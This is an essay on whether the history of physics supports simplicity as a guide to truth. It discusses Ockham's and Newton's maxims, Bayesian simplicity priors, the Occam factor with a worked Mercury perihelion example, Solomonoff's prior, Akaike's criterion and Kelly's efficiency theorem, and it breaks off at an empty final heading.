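# Has the history of physics vindicated simplicity as a guide to truth?

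## What it would mean for simplicity to be a guide to truth

The principle of simplicity, or Occam's razor, holds that when two theories account for the same facts, the simpler one is preferable. Many physicists go further and treat simplicity as evidence, expecting the simpler theory to be the true one. Albert Einstein put this view strongly in a 1954 letter to the physicist David Bohm, quoted in the philosophical study *Dark Matter* (2024). He was looking for a theory that would join gravity to electromagnetism, and he wrote that "the faith in this logical simplicity is our best guide", good enough that the search could start from relatively little empirical knowledge. The history of physics offers a way to check this view, because physicists have spent centuries choosing between rival theories, and in many cases later evidence has shown which one was closer to the truth.

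The answer matters most where data are scarce, because physicists there must decide which ideas to work on long before an experiment can help. *Do Physicists Have Faith?* (2026), an essay on a survey of physicists' opinions, reports one critic's worry that when there is little evidence, mathematical beauty, prestige and loyalty to a community can have more influence on what people believe.

People who build machines to do science face the same decision, because infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of data and a program needs a rule for ranking them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, and revise their beliefs in response to the results. Such systems are often designed to prefer short formulas. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that a machine will learn to explain only under explicit pressure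 towards compact structure. *OptScientist* (2026) presents an AI system for finding laws in data, and lists among its merits that the laws it finds use close to the minimum number of parameters. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also want machines that look for simpler theories, but they warn that compact laws tend to exist where events at one scale of size or energy hardly depend on the details at another. In much of chemistry, biology and the physics of solids, the scales do not separate like this, and a machine that searched only for an elegant theory there might never find one.

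### Ockham's maxim and Newton's rule

The razor is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives his own wording as "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The more famous line about not multiplying entities appears nowhere in his texts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. Ockham offered his principle as a caution, which experience, Scripture, or reasoning from self-evident premises could override.

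In the *Principia*, which set out his theory of gravity, Isaac Newton told readers to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the phenomena, and he gave a reason: "Nature is simple and does not indulge in the luxury of superfluous causes." According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, he printed this as a hypothesis in 1687 and made it his first rule of reasoning only in 1713. He may not have meant it as a general method. The University of Oxford's *Discovered* describes a manuscript find by the historian Dmitri Levitin, who argues that the rules were part of a polemic.

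Whatever Newton's purpose, his reason is a claim about the world, and it could be false. Ockham's caution carries less risk of error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the difference by distinguishing two razors. Suppose that A is enough to explain some event. Someone using the "razor of silence" asserts A and leaves open whether B is also present. Someone using the "razor of denial" also concludes that B is absent, and so can be wrong about B in a way that the first person can't.

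### Five things that "simple" can mean

Neither maxim contains a definition of simplicity, and physicists use the word for at least five things.

*Syntactic simplicity*, or elegance, means that a theory's basic principles or equations are few and brief. Einstein used "simplicity" in this sense. In a lecture published in 1934, quoted in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, he measured it by the number of "logically independent conceptual elements" a theory needs.

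A theory has *parsimony* if it requires few things, or few kinds of things, to exist. Usually only the number of kinds matters, so the nearly 10²⁵ molecules in a glass of water don't count against the atomic theory.

An *adjustable parameter* is a number that a theory doesn't specify and that physicists set by fitting the theory to data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two. A parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three, and the third lets it bend to fit a wider range of data.

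*Unification* is the explanation of several separate regularities by one principle, as when a single law of gravity covers falling apples and orbiting planets.

A theory has a *symmetry* when some change, such as rotating the whole experiment, leaves its equations unchanged. Symmetry counts as a kind of simplicity because it rules out some possible laws. For example, if no direction in space is special, the strength of the force between two small charges at rest can depend on the distance between them but not on the direction from one to the other.

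Parsimony and syntactic simplicity can conflict, as *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen 2022) shows with an example from electromagnetism. The standard theory posits charged particles and an electromagnetic field that fills space. Its laws are short. Maxwell's equations govern the field, and the Lorentz force law gives the force it exerts on a particle. Suppose we remove the field from the theory's world and add one enormous law that specifies the value the field would have had at every point of space and every moment. The particles move exactly as before, so no experiment whose result shows up in the positions of particles can tell the two theories apart. The second theory is more parsimonious, since its world contains only particles, but its laws are extremely complex syntactically. Chen keeps the field, and probably any physicist would.

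That preference seems to be general. In *Theoretical Virtues*, Schindler (2022) surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers, and all three groups ranked syntactic simplicity above parsimony. Unification raises a similar problem, because one process that explains two sets of observations may be more complicated than either of the processes it replaces.

Another weakness of syntactic simplicity is that it depends on the language used. A circle of radius 5 around the origin has the equation r = 5 in polar coordinates (distance and angle), but x² + y² = 25 in ordinary x and y. The horizontal line y = 2 is simpler in x and y, since its polar equation is r = 2/sin θ. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) makes the general point that simple means "simple to us, when stated in terms of our concepts". A machine's concepts are whatever its designers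 supplied, so the choice of language becomes part of its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some hypotheses over others that fit its data equally well.

### Four claims that go by the same name

"Simpler theories are better" can mean any of the following.

1. Simpler theories are more often true.
2. Simpler theories predict new data better.
3. Simpler theories are better to try first.
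4. Simpler theories are easier to use.

Few people dispute that simpler theories are easier to use, but this doesn't prove anything about nature. Engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate, because Newton's is simpler and the difference in accuracy is far too small to affect a bridge.

The claim that we should try simple theories first is advice about the order of search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes it from the claim about truth, because adopting a theory as a working theory and believing it need different justifications. Even in a thoroughly complicated world, a physicist might do well to start with simple theories if they were quicker to test and discard.

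Predictive accuracy is also different from truth. Suppose the real relation between two quantities is a very gentle curve, and we have ten noisy measurements of it. A formula with ten adjustable parameters can pass through every point, but much of its wiggling will follow the noise, so it will predict new measurements poorly. This is called overfitting. A straight line may well predict the new measurements better, even though it is false. The philosopher Malcolm Forster, whom the encyclopedia cites, thinks scientists usually care more about predictive accuracy than about the chance that a hypothesis is exactly right.

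The remaining claim, that simplicity is a guide to truth, is the one Einstein and Newton made and the hardest to defend. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for it under any definition of simplicity. In Schindler's survey, social scientists were especially inclined to treat simplicity as bearing on truth, while philosophers were not. Switching between the claims without saying so can mislead. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects to one such switch in machine learning, where the word "Occam" suggests a general method but refers to a substantive assumption about which models are good.

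### Simplicity as a probability

Probability theory gives the claim about truth an exact form. Let H be a hypothesis and D some data. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of H before anyone considers D. The *likelihood*, P(D | H), is the probability that D would turn up if H were true. Bayes' theorem combines them into the probability of H once the data are in:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

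The denominator, P(D), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses in play.

Suppose there are just two hypotheses about how far a spring stretches under a load. According to S, the stretch is strictly proportional to the load. According to C, there is a small extra term of a definite size, so that heavy loads stretch the spring a little more. A physicist who favours simplicity gives S a prior of 0.8 and C a prior of 0.2. The physicist then obtains measurements that had a probability of 0.1 if S is true and 0.3 if C is true. Likelihood times prior is 0.08 for S and 0.06 for C, so the probability of S is now 0.08/0.14, or about 57%. A colleague who started with even priors gets 0.05 for S and 0.15 for C from the same data, and so gives S only 25% and favours C.

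More data will bring them together. After a second, independent set of measurements with the same likelihoods, the first physicist's products are 0.008 and 0.018, and the probability of S falls to 31%. But if the likelihoods had been equal all along, that probability would have stayed at 80% however many measurements were made, and only the preference for simplicity would have favoured S.

A *simplicity prior* of this kind, which gives simpler hypotheses more probability than complex ones, can be checked against the historical record. "A guide is not a guarantee," as Chen writes, and one failure would not refute a prior of 0.8 for the simpler theory. But over many cases in which rival theories fit the data equally well, the simpler one should turn out to be right about four times in five. If it were right only half the time, the prior would be unjustified. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces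 the idea of writing simplicity into the prior to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, and distinguishes it from the Occam factor, which automatically penalizes flexible theories for spreading their predictions over many possible outcomes.

### What to ask of a historical case

Anecdotes about simple theories that triumphed are easy to collect. For a case to count as evidence, it has to survive five questions.

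1. *Which rivals existed at the time?* *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (2024) distinguishes preferring the simpler of several theories that explain the same observations from wishing for something simpler than a theory that has no competitor. Only the preference between actual rivals produces contests that simplicity can win or lose.
2. *In what sense was one of them simpler?* A victory for parsimony is no evidence for elegance.
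3. *Did they fit the data equally well?* If not, the likelihoods may account for the result without any help from the prior. The biologist Kent Holsinger, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought equal fits comparatively rare.
4. *What decided between them?* If scientists picked the simpler theory because it was simpler, and no measurement ever tested the choice, the case is a record of their taste.
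5. *How does the winner stand today?*

An episode from biology, which the same encyclopedia entry treats as an instructive test of parsimony, illustrates these questions. Regions on either side of an ocean or mountain range mostly have different species, but a few species live on both sides. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace explained these exceptions by rare crossings on winds, currents or floating ice. Their opponents held that the land itself had changed. Some proposed land bridges that had since sunk, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat proposed shifts of the Earth's crust. These were real rivals to the theory of crossings, which was more parsimonious because it needed no lost bridges or moving continents. On the evidence then available, the more elaborate theories were not clearly better in other respects.

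Evidence from the sea floor, mostly from the 1960s, settled the question of the continents against parsimony by showing that they move. But most of the great sunken land bridges that had been proposed never existed, and biologists still explain the life of many remote islands by rare crossings. This makes the case hard to count as either a win or a loss for parsimony.

The dispute is partly over what "true" means. If only exact truth counted, nearly every theory in the record would be false, including the successful ones, and history could not favour simple theories or complex ones. Copernicus wrongly gave the planets circular orbits, yet, as PhilPapers notes, his model seems closer to the truth than Ptolemy's. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to be able to say with a good conscience that Einstein's theory of gravity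 is not true but is a better approximation than Newton's.

Some false claims are closer to the truth than others. The solar system has eight planets, so the claim that it has nine is closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness*, 2001). Defining closeness to the truth in general is much harder. Popper proposed a definition that compared the true and false consequences of theories, but in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under his definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Philosophers have since proposed many replacements. A historical comparison doesn't need a general definition if it sticks to specifics, such as how accurate a theory's predictions are, over what range they hold, and which of the things it introduced turned out to exist.

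When we compare a simpler theory with its rivals, "true" has to mean better supported than the rivals and closer to the truth, as far as we can now tell. This standard is not neutral, because physicists chose some of today's theories partly for their simplicity. An old theory may therefore agree with a current one because both suited the same taste. The best protection against this bias is a measurement that nobody had made when physicists were choosing between the theories, and that could have gone against the simpler one.

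## Arguments that simpler theories are more probable

A physicist who gives the simpler of two theories a prior probability of 0.8 needs a reason for that number. The historical record might provide one, and since 1921 mathematicians and statisticians have also tried to derive one from probability theory.

### Wrinch, Jeffreys and the simplicity postulate

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys were trying to repair an old rule for choosing priors, the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless we know of a reason not to. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad worked out what this rule implies for general laws. Suppose England has n birds and we don't know how many of them have beaks. The rule gives each number from 0 to n the same prior, 1/(n + 1). If we then examine m birds and all of them have beaks, the probability that all n do is (m + 1)/(n + 1). Someone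 who had examined one in every thousand of the birds, and found a beak on each, would therefore give the law that all of England's birds have beaks a probability of about 1/1000. Jeffreys objected that this "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's" (quoted in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, 2023).

Wrinch and Jeffreys solved this by giving the law itself a share of the prior probability that doesn't shrink as the population grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reproduces a formula from 1932 that shows how much difference this makes. If the law has prior probability k, and the rest is spread evenly over all possible proportions of exceptions, then after N observations without an exception the probability of the law is (N + 1)k/(Nk + 1). With k at only 1%, observing a thousand beaked birds raises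 the law's probability to 91%, however many birds remain unseen.

This repair does not favour simple laws over complicated ones. Wrinch and Jeffreys brought in simplicity when they turned to quantitative laws, because there are infinitely many of those. The distance a body has moved might stay constant, grow in proportion to time, or involve the square or cube of the time, and so on. If all these laws had the same prior, it would have to be zero, and no data could raise it. So the priors have to form a series that adds up to one, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... Wrinch and Jeffreys put the laws in order of complexity, with the simplest first. In their 1923 paper, excerpted in MacTutor's *Dorothy Wrinch's early papers*, they concluded that the priors "are not all equal, the simpler in fact having the higher probabilities". Jeffreys later called this the simplicity postulate.

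The mathematics requires unequal priors, but not that simpler theories get the higher ones. Jeffreys justified that order by appealing to the practice of physicists, who try a constant first, then a straight line, then a curve. This describes their habits accurately enough, but it can't show that the habits lead to the truth.

Jeffreys also proposed measuring a law's complexity by writing it as a differential equation and adding up its order (the highest derivative in it), its degree (the power to which that derivative is raised) and the absolute values of its coefficients. A law whose total is k gets a prior of 2⁻ᵏ. A body at rest obeys ds/dt = 0, which has a complexity of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and so a prior of 1/8. Constant speed, d²s/dt² = 0, gets 1/16, and constant acceleration, d³s/dt³ = 0, gets 1/32. Differentiating removes adjustable parameters such as the starting position. If they could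 vary continuously, they would turn one law into more laws than any series could list. The 1923 paper drew the awkward conclusion that neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's equation can be in its fundamental form, since Newton's law contains the mass of the attracting body and Einstein's equation contains the density of matter.

Karl Popper found a contradiction in the scheme. Every straight line is also a parabola y = a + bx + cx² with c = 0, so "the law is a parabola" can't be less probable than "the law is a straight line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that only curves with nonzero c should count as parabolas. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine what the priors should be, and Jeffreys himself doubted that the postulate would ever be precise enough to do so for all laws. *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015) makes the same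 complaint about Occam's razor generally, arguing that it provides no constructive way to derive a model's prior.

### The automatic penalty on flexible theories

Probability theory also favours some simple theories even if every theory starts with the same prior. According to *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992), the tests that Jeffreys developed in the 1930s already had this effect, although he never said outright that it was a form of Occam's razor. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the connection explicit in 1979, and *It's all in your head* notes that Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter independently reached a similar conclusion soon afterwards.

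*Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice Jeffreys Already Did It*, from Bayesian Spectacles, illustrates the argument with a die that has 6, 12 or 60 sides. Someone rolls it and gets a 5. The probability of a 5 is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60, so the roll favours the six-sided die over the sixty-sided one by ten to one. All three dice can produce a 5, but each die's probabilities must add up to one, and the sixty-sided die divides that total among many more results.

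A theory with an adjustable parameter is in the position of the die with many sides. Suppose that theory B has one parameter, θ, and that before the experiment θ could lie anywhere in a range of width W, with equal probability throughout. Let L(θ) be the likelihood for a given value of θ. The probability that B as a whole gives to the data D, which statisticians call the *evidence*, is the average of L(θ) over the range:

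$$P(D \mid B) = \int L(\theta)\,\frac{1}{W}\,d\theta$$

If the data pin θ down well, L(θ) is a narrow peak of height L_max and width w, and is close to zero everywhere else. The area under the peak is roughly L_max × w, so

$$P(D \mid B) \approx L_{\max} \times \frac{w}{W}$$

Here L_max is the likelihood at the best fit, w is the posterior width (the range of values that remain plausible given the data), and the ratio w/W is the Occam factor. If an experiment narrows θ to a hundredth of its original range, the Occam factor is 1/100. For the data to support both theories equally, B's best fit must then make the data a hundred times more probable than a rival without adjustable parameters does.

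This explains why physicists don't simply choose the theory that fits best. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* points out that if only fit mattered, the more complicated theory would always win, because an extra parameter can only improve the fit.

### A calculation for Mercury

Mercury's orbit is a real example. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, advances by 5,599 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The slow change in the direction of Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for 531, which leaves about 43. Astronomers who kept Newton's theory tried to explain the remainder with an unseen planet called Vulcan, rings of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, or a small change to the exponent in Newton's law. Each explanation had at least one number they could adjust to fit the observations.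 General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, gives the extra 43 arcseconds with no number to adjust.

Jefferys and Berger worked out how strongly this should have counted in Einstein's favour. They took their data from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer arguing against relativity. Poor gave an observed anomaly of 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2.0, and quoted Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

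E is general relativity, and F is a Newtonian theory with an adjustable extra advance, α. Under E, the observation should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The curve's height at 41.6 is about 0.16.

For F, Jefferys and Berger needed a prior for α. They centred it on zero, because Newton's theory had worked so well that large departures from it were less believable than small ones, and they gave it a standard deviation of 50. An effect that shifted Mercury's perihelion by as much as 100 arcseconds would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Adding the measurement error gives a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of √(50² + 2²) = 50.04, and its height at 41.6 is only 0.0056. The ratio of the two heights is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the data multiply the odds between the theories:

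$$B = \frac{P(41.6 \mid E)}{P(41.6 \mid F)} \approx \frac{0.16}{0.0056} \approx 28.6$$

(The last figure comes from the unrounded heights.) With α set to 41.6, F matches the observation exactly, and its best-fit likelihood of 0.20 is a little higher than the 0.16 for Einstein's theory. But F's Occam factor is about 1/35, because most of its probability went to advances that astronomers didn't observe.

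The choice of 50 is open to question. The same formula gives these results for other widths:

| Standard deviation of the prior for α (arcseconds per century) | Bayes factor in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 42 | 27.8 (the minimum) |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 203 |

For wide priors, the Bayes factor grows in proportion to the width without limit, so a supporter of Einstein could make the evidence look as strong as desired by allowing absurd values of α. The factor also rises when the prior is very narrow around zero, because such a prior implies hardly any anomaly, which the observation contradicts. No width brings the factor below 27.76. Jefferys and Berger also dropped the assumption that the prior is a bell curve, and found that the factor is at least 15 for any prior that is symmetrical about zero and decreases on both sides.

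The result is less robust than it looks, because every one of these priors is centred on zero. A prior centred on 41.6, with a standard deviation of 2, lowers the factor to about 1.1. Jefferys and Berger would reject such a prior, since the prior is meant to describe what F predicts before anyone sees the data. But astronomers had known about the anomaly since the nineteenth century, so nobody in 1921 could choose a prior in ignorance of it.

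The probability that a theory is true also depends on the prior odds, not just the Bayes factor. With a Bayes factor of 28.6, an astronomer who initially thought the odds were 100 to 1 against general relativity would have ended up with odds of 100 to 28.6 against, or a 22% probability that it was true.

### What the penalty does and doesn't assume

General relativity is not simpler than Newton's theory in every sense, since its field equations are far longer when written out in full. That length doesn't affect the Occam factor, which depends only on how widely a theory spreads its predictions.

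It can even favour the less parsimonious hypothesis. Jefferys and Berger describe a table of sines with 1,000 entries, about 100 of which could be rounded either up or down, and the compiler chose at random. Another publisher's table has the same roundings in all of these entries. The probability of this is 1 if the publisher copied, but 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, if the publisher calculated the table independently. The match therefore overwhelmingly favours copying, even though copying requires a connection between the two tables and independent calculation does not.

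Even an additional parameter doesn't always count against a theory. *It's all in your head* compares two laws for a falling object, one with terms up to the square of the time and one with an extra term in the cube. Four measurements favour the shorter law by about 120 to 1 if the coefficient of the extra term has a prior width of 50 metres per second cubed, which might suit a fluttering sheet of paper. If the term stands for a possible drift in the strength of gravity, which could only be tiny, a prior width far below 1 is more sensible. The data then hardly favour either law, because the narrower prior makes the longer law less flexible even though its formula is the same length.

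So the penalty doesn't assume that nature is simple. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, distinguishes it from the aesthetic argument that a beautiful theory is more likely to be correct. In a complicated world, accurate measurements would soon depart from the sharp predictions of an over-simple theory, and its poor fit would outweigh any Occam factor. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to MacKay in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), welcomed the argument as it applied to wiggly curves but almost always wanted a bigger model than the one he was using.

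The calculation assumes that the sharp theory deserves a substantial prior. Jeffreys, quoted by Etz and Wagenmakers, considered his main contribution to statistics to be "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the other half over a range. Even odds between E and F similarly put half the probability on a single value, 42.9, while only about 1% of F's half lies within one arcsecond of that value. Favoring 42.9 this heavily would be indefensible if someone had chosen the number arbitrarily, but it was reasonable because the number followed from a theory that Einstein had other reasons to propose.

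The Occam factor also can't help choose between two theories that have no adjustable parameters. *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity* (2008) compares the natural numbers with the Niven numbers, which are those divisible by the sum of their own digits. Both sequences run from 1 to 10, but the next Niven number is 12. Someone who has seen only the first ten terms will expect 11, even though those terms have probability 1 under both hypotheses. Only a prior can favour 11, and the essay describes that prior as an unproved faith in simplicity.

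### Solomonoff's prior and the choice of language

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a simplicity prior that covers such cases. If the shortest computer program that generates a hypothesis's predictions is K bits long, the hypothesis has a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. This is the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every additional bit halves the prior. "List the numbers from 1 upwards" needs a shorter program than "list the numbers that are divisible by the sum of their digits", at least in any familiar programming language, so the natural numbers get the higher prior.

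No program can work out K for every hypothesis, so scientists can only approximate this prior. A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Take two general-purpose languages, U and V. It is always possible to write an interpreter in V, a program that runs any program written in U. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest U program for a hypothesis h, and the result is a V program for h. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

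$$K_V(h) \le K_U(h) + c$$

The same reasoning works in the other direction, with an interpreter for V written in U. So changing the language changes the length of any hypothesis by at most a constant that is the same for all hypotheses. This constant matters less and less as evidence accumulates without limit.

The choice of language can matter a great deal when evidence is finite. General relativity would be short in a language with built-in commands for curved spacetime, but long in one with built-in commands for forces between bodies, where Newton's theory would be short. The Bayes factor of 28.6 for Mercury is equivalent to just under 5 bits, because 2⁵ is 32. If switching languages changed the difference in length between the theories by only 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of ordinary text, it would take about 21 independent measurements, each as strong as the one for Mercury,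 to offset the change.

The theorem does not limit the size of the constant. For any hypothesis, however contrived, that fits a finite set of data, someone can design a language that expresses it in a single short command. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, names this as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, since the language "could be chosen to fit any arbitrary measure of 'simplicity' on finite data". Musat also mentions a possible remedy from Ebtekar and colleagues, who would measure the length of a program that has access to all the information already available. That would rule out languages contrived for the purpose. It would also make existing physics part of the standard for judging the simplicity of new theories, so a theory close to existing ones would count as simple partly because it was familiar.

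If the true law has a program of K bits, Solomonoff's prior guarantees that the probability it gives the data will never be more than 2ᴷ times smaller than the probability the law gives them, however much data comes in. But any prior that gives the true law some positive probability p has the same kind of guarantee, with 1/p in place of 2ᴷ. The guarantee requires only that the prior not rule out the true law, so it would also hold for a prior that preferred longer programs up to some enormous length.

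### Must every prior favour simple theories in the end?

The phrase "up to some enormous length" matters because no prior can prefer longer programs for ever. Some people see this as proof that a preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Their argument starts with an infinite list of hypotheses, no two of which can both be true, with only finitely many at each level of complexity. The priors add up to at most one, so fewer than a thousand hypotheses can have a prior above 1/1000, and only finitely many can exceed any given positive value. For any hypothesis with a positive prior, then, only finitely many others can be as probable, so beyond some level of complexity every hypothesis is less probable.

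This proof is correct, but it has little bearing on physics. One reason is that it doesn't depend on anything special about simplicity. If formulas are ranked by how many times the letter x occurs in them, or by how much ink it takes to print them, the same reasoning shows that every prior must eventually favour the low ranks, as long as each rank contains finitely many formulas.

The decline can also be extremely slow. *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* gives an example in which the priors are proportional to 1/100², 1/101², 1/102² and so on. The simplest hypothesis gets about 0.0100, the next 0.0098 and the one after that 0.0096. Each is only about 2% more probable than its successor, and a single mildly informative measurement would outweigh that. The argument permits these priors as well as the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in which each hypothesis is as probable as all the more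 complex ones put together.

It also allows the truth to be almost certainly complex. Suppose that there are 2ᵐ possible laws of length m, and that someone gives a probability of 1/1000 to each length from 1 to 1,000 and divides it equally among the laws of that length. Each law of length 10 is then twice as probable as each law of length 11, but the probability that the true law has a length of 10 or less is only 1%. A shorter law is more probable here only because fewer laws share the probability given to its length.

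Finally, the argument doesn't establish where the decline has to begin. A prior could rise with complexity through the first billion hypotheses before falling. Physicists compare only a handful of theories, such as general relativity and a few modified versions of Newton's theory, and for any finite set of theories there is a consistent prior that gives the most complicated one the highest probability.

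## Arguments that do not assume a simple world

Even if simple theories are no more likely to be true than complicated ones, there may be good reasons to use them, or to start with them. Statisticians and philosophers have offered reasons based on how accurately theories predict, how often scientists have to change their minds, and what guarantees are available to someone who learns from examples.

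### Fitting curves to noisy points

Suppose y depends on x according to the law y = x + 0.03x². A physicist who doesn't know this law measures y once at each of x = 1, 2, ..., 10, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The physicist then fits polynomials by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the points. The table gives the average of this sum over many repetitions of the experiment, both for the fitted points and for ten new measurements, not used in the fitting, at the same values of x.

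| Fitted curve | Adjustable parameters | Squared error on the old points | Squared error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 155.4 | 157.4 |
| Straight line | 2 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Parabola | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Fifth degree | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Ninth degree | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Every extra parameter improves the fit to the old points, until the ninth-degree curve passes through all ten. The flexible curves fit the new points badly because they have overfitted the old ones. The constant fits both sets badly because it can't capture the rise in y.

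The straight line predicts best and the parabola slightly worse, although the true law is a parabola. The best straight line is within 0.36 of the true curve at every measured point, so its misfit adds only about 0.5 to its total squared error, while estimating a third coefficient from such noisy points adds 1. Even a physicist who knew that the law was curved would therefore, on average, make better predictions with the line. With ten measurements at each value of x instead of one, the line's misfit would add about 4.8 and the third coefficient still only 1, so the parabola would predict better.

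### Akaike's criterion

The physicist can't know the values in the last column of the table before making new measurements. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate them from the existing data points.

In each row, the error on the new points exceeds the error on the old ones by twice the number of parameters. For the parabola, 13 is 7 + 6. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of squares. A curve with d fitted parameters therefore has a log-likelihood that is, on average, d higher on the old points than on new ones. Akaike showed that the same correction works for many other kinds of model. His criterion is to choose the model with the highest value of

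$$\log L_{\max} - d$$

where L_max is the likelihood at the best fit. Unlike the Occam factor, this penalty doesn't depend on how widely a parameter could have varied before the experiment.

Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, applies the criterion to 100 tosses of a coin. One model fixes the chance of heads at 1/2, and the other lets it take any value. The adjustable model always fits at least as well, but its penalty of 1 outweighs the better fit whenever the number of heads is between 43 and 57. A fair coin will give a number outside that range about 13% of the time, and the criterion will then select the wrong model. With more tosses, the error rate settles at about 16%. Someone trying only to find out whether the coin was exactly fair would want a heavier penalty.

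The criterion also requires that the new data come from the same source as the old and that there be enough data for averages to follow a bell curve. The usual derivation further assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities. Norton considers this the essential assumption, but it can't hold for every model in a comparison if the models have no hypotheses in common. The polynomial example doesn't depend on this assumption, because the size of the noise is known and a false curve's misfit adds the same amount to both columns. Subtracting d is therefore the right correction whether or not the true law belongs to the family.

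Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, brought Akaike's result to philosophers' attention. They argued that data can support one form of curve over another, because the data can be used to estimate how accurately each form will predict. Many had thought that data can't do this, and that a prior, a taste for simplicity or a background theory has to settle the form. Forster and Sober extended the argument to parsimony, unification and scientists' suspicion of ad hoc theories.

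Norton thinks they went too far when they applied it to the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy, which didn't depend on random noise in the data. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper found cases in which the criterion selects hypotheses that extrapolate badly. The polynomial example has the same weakness. At x = 20, the best straight line for the original range is about 6 too low, or six times the typical measurement error, and the criterion does not indicate this.

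Accurate prediction is also a more modest goal than truth. Norton points out that the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone correctly predicted that spring would return every year. Sometimes there is nothing left to predict, as when archaeologists have mapped all the bone fragments at a site and want to know whether they came from one source or two.

### Changing one's mind as rarely as possible

The philosopher Kevin Kelly wanted to defend the razor as a way to find true theories. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he reviews the textbook defences and judges them all "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". His own defence relies on the fact that small effects can go undetected for a long time.

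Suppose a law contains a finite number of small corrections, and physicists want to know how many. Better instruments reveal them one at a time, with no false alarms. No instrument can show that none are left, because the next correction may be too small for it to detect. Anna always answers with the number found so far, while Ben expects one more.

Before any correction is discovered, Anna's answer is 0 and Ben's is 1. If years pass without a correction, Ben eventually has to change his answer to 0, because otherwise he would be wrong forever in a world without corrections. Suppose the first correction is discovered just after that. Anna changes her mind for the first time, from 0 to 1. Ben changes his for the second time, from 0 to 2, and if another long wait follows, he will have to retreat to 1. In a world with k corrections, Anna changes her mind k times, but Ben may have to change his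 2k + 1 times.

Kelly proved a general version of this result, the *Ockham efficiency theorem*. As Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson summarise it, scientists who follow the razor retract their opinions less often and sooner than those who don't. The comparison is between worst cases, so someone who guessed 1 from the start might never have to change their mind in a world with exactly one correction. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also extended the theorem to scientists who choose their answers partly at random.

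The theorem doesn't make Anna's current answer probable, and she could be wrong for decades. Kelly also doesn't expect the world to be simple. In *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, Kelly and Genin (2014) mention the discovery that some particle processes distinguish left from right, which refuted a simpler assumption and led to a Nobel Prize.

Kelly's argument works because a world with one correction can look for years like a world with none, but a correction can't disappear once physicists have found it. Many pairs of rival theories lack this asymmetry. For example, the earlier sequence from 1 to 10 could be either the natural numbers or the Niven numbers. If these are the only candidates, the next term will settle the matter, and someone who guesses wrong will change their mind once, whichever sequence they chose. So the theorem gives no reason to expect 11 rather than 12.

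The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, is sympathetic to the argument. In *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi (2016) calls any hope that the truth is simple "flat-out contradicted by experience", but values the razor as a guide to inquiry. Shalizi finds some of the proofs' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, however, and thinks the connection between the razor and efficient inquiry still needs work.

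### Guarantees from learning theory

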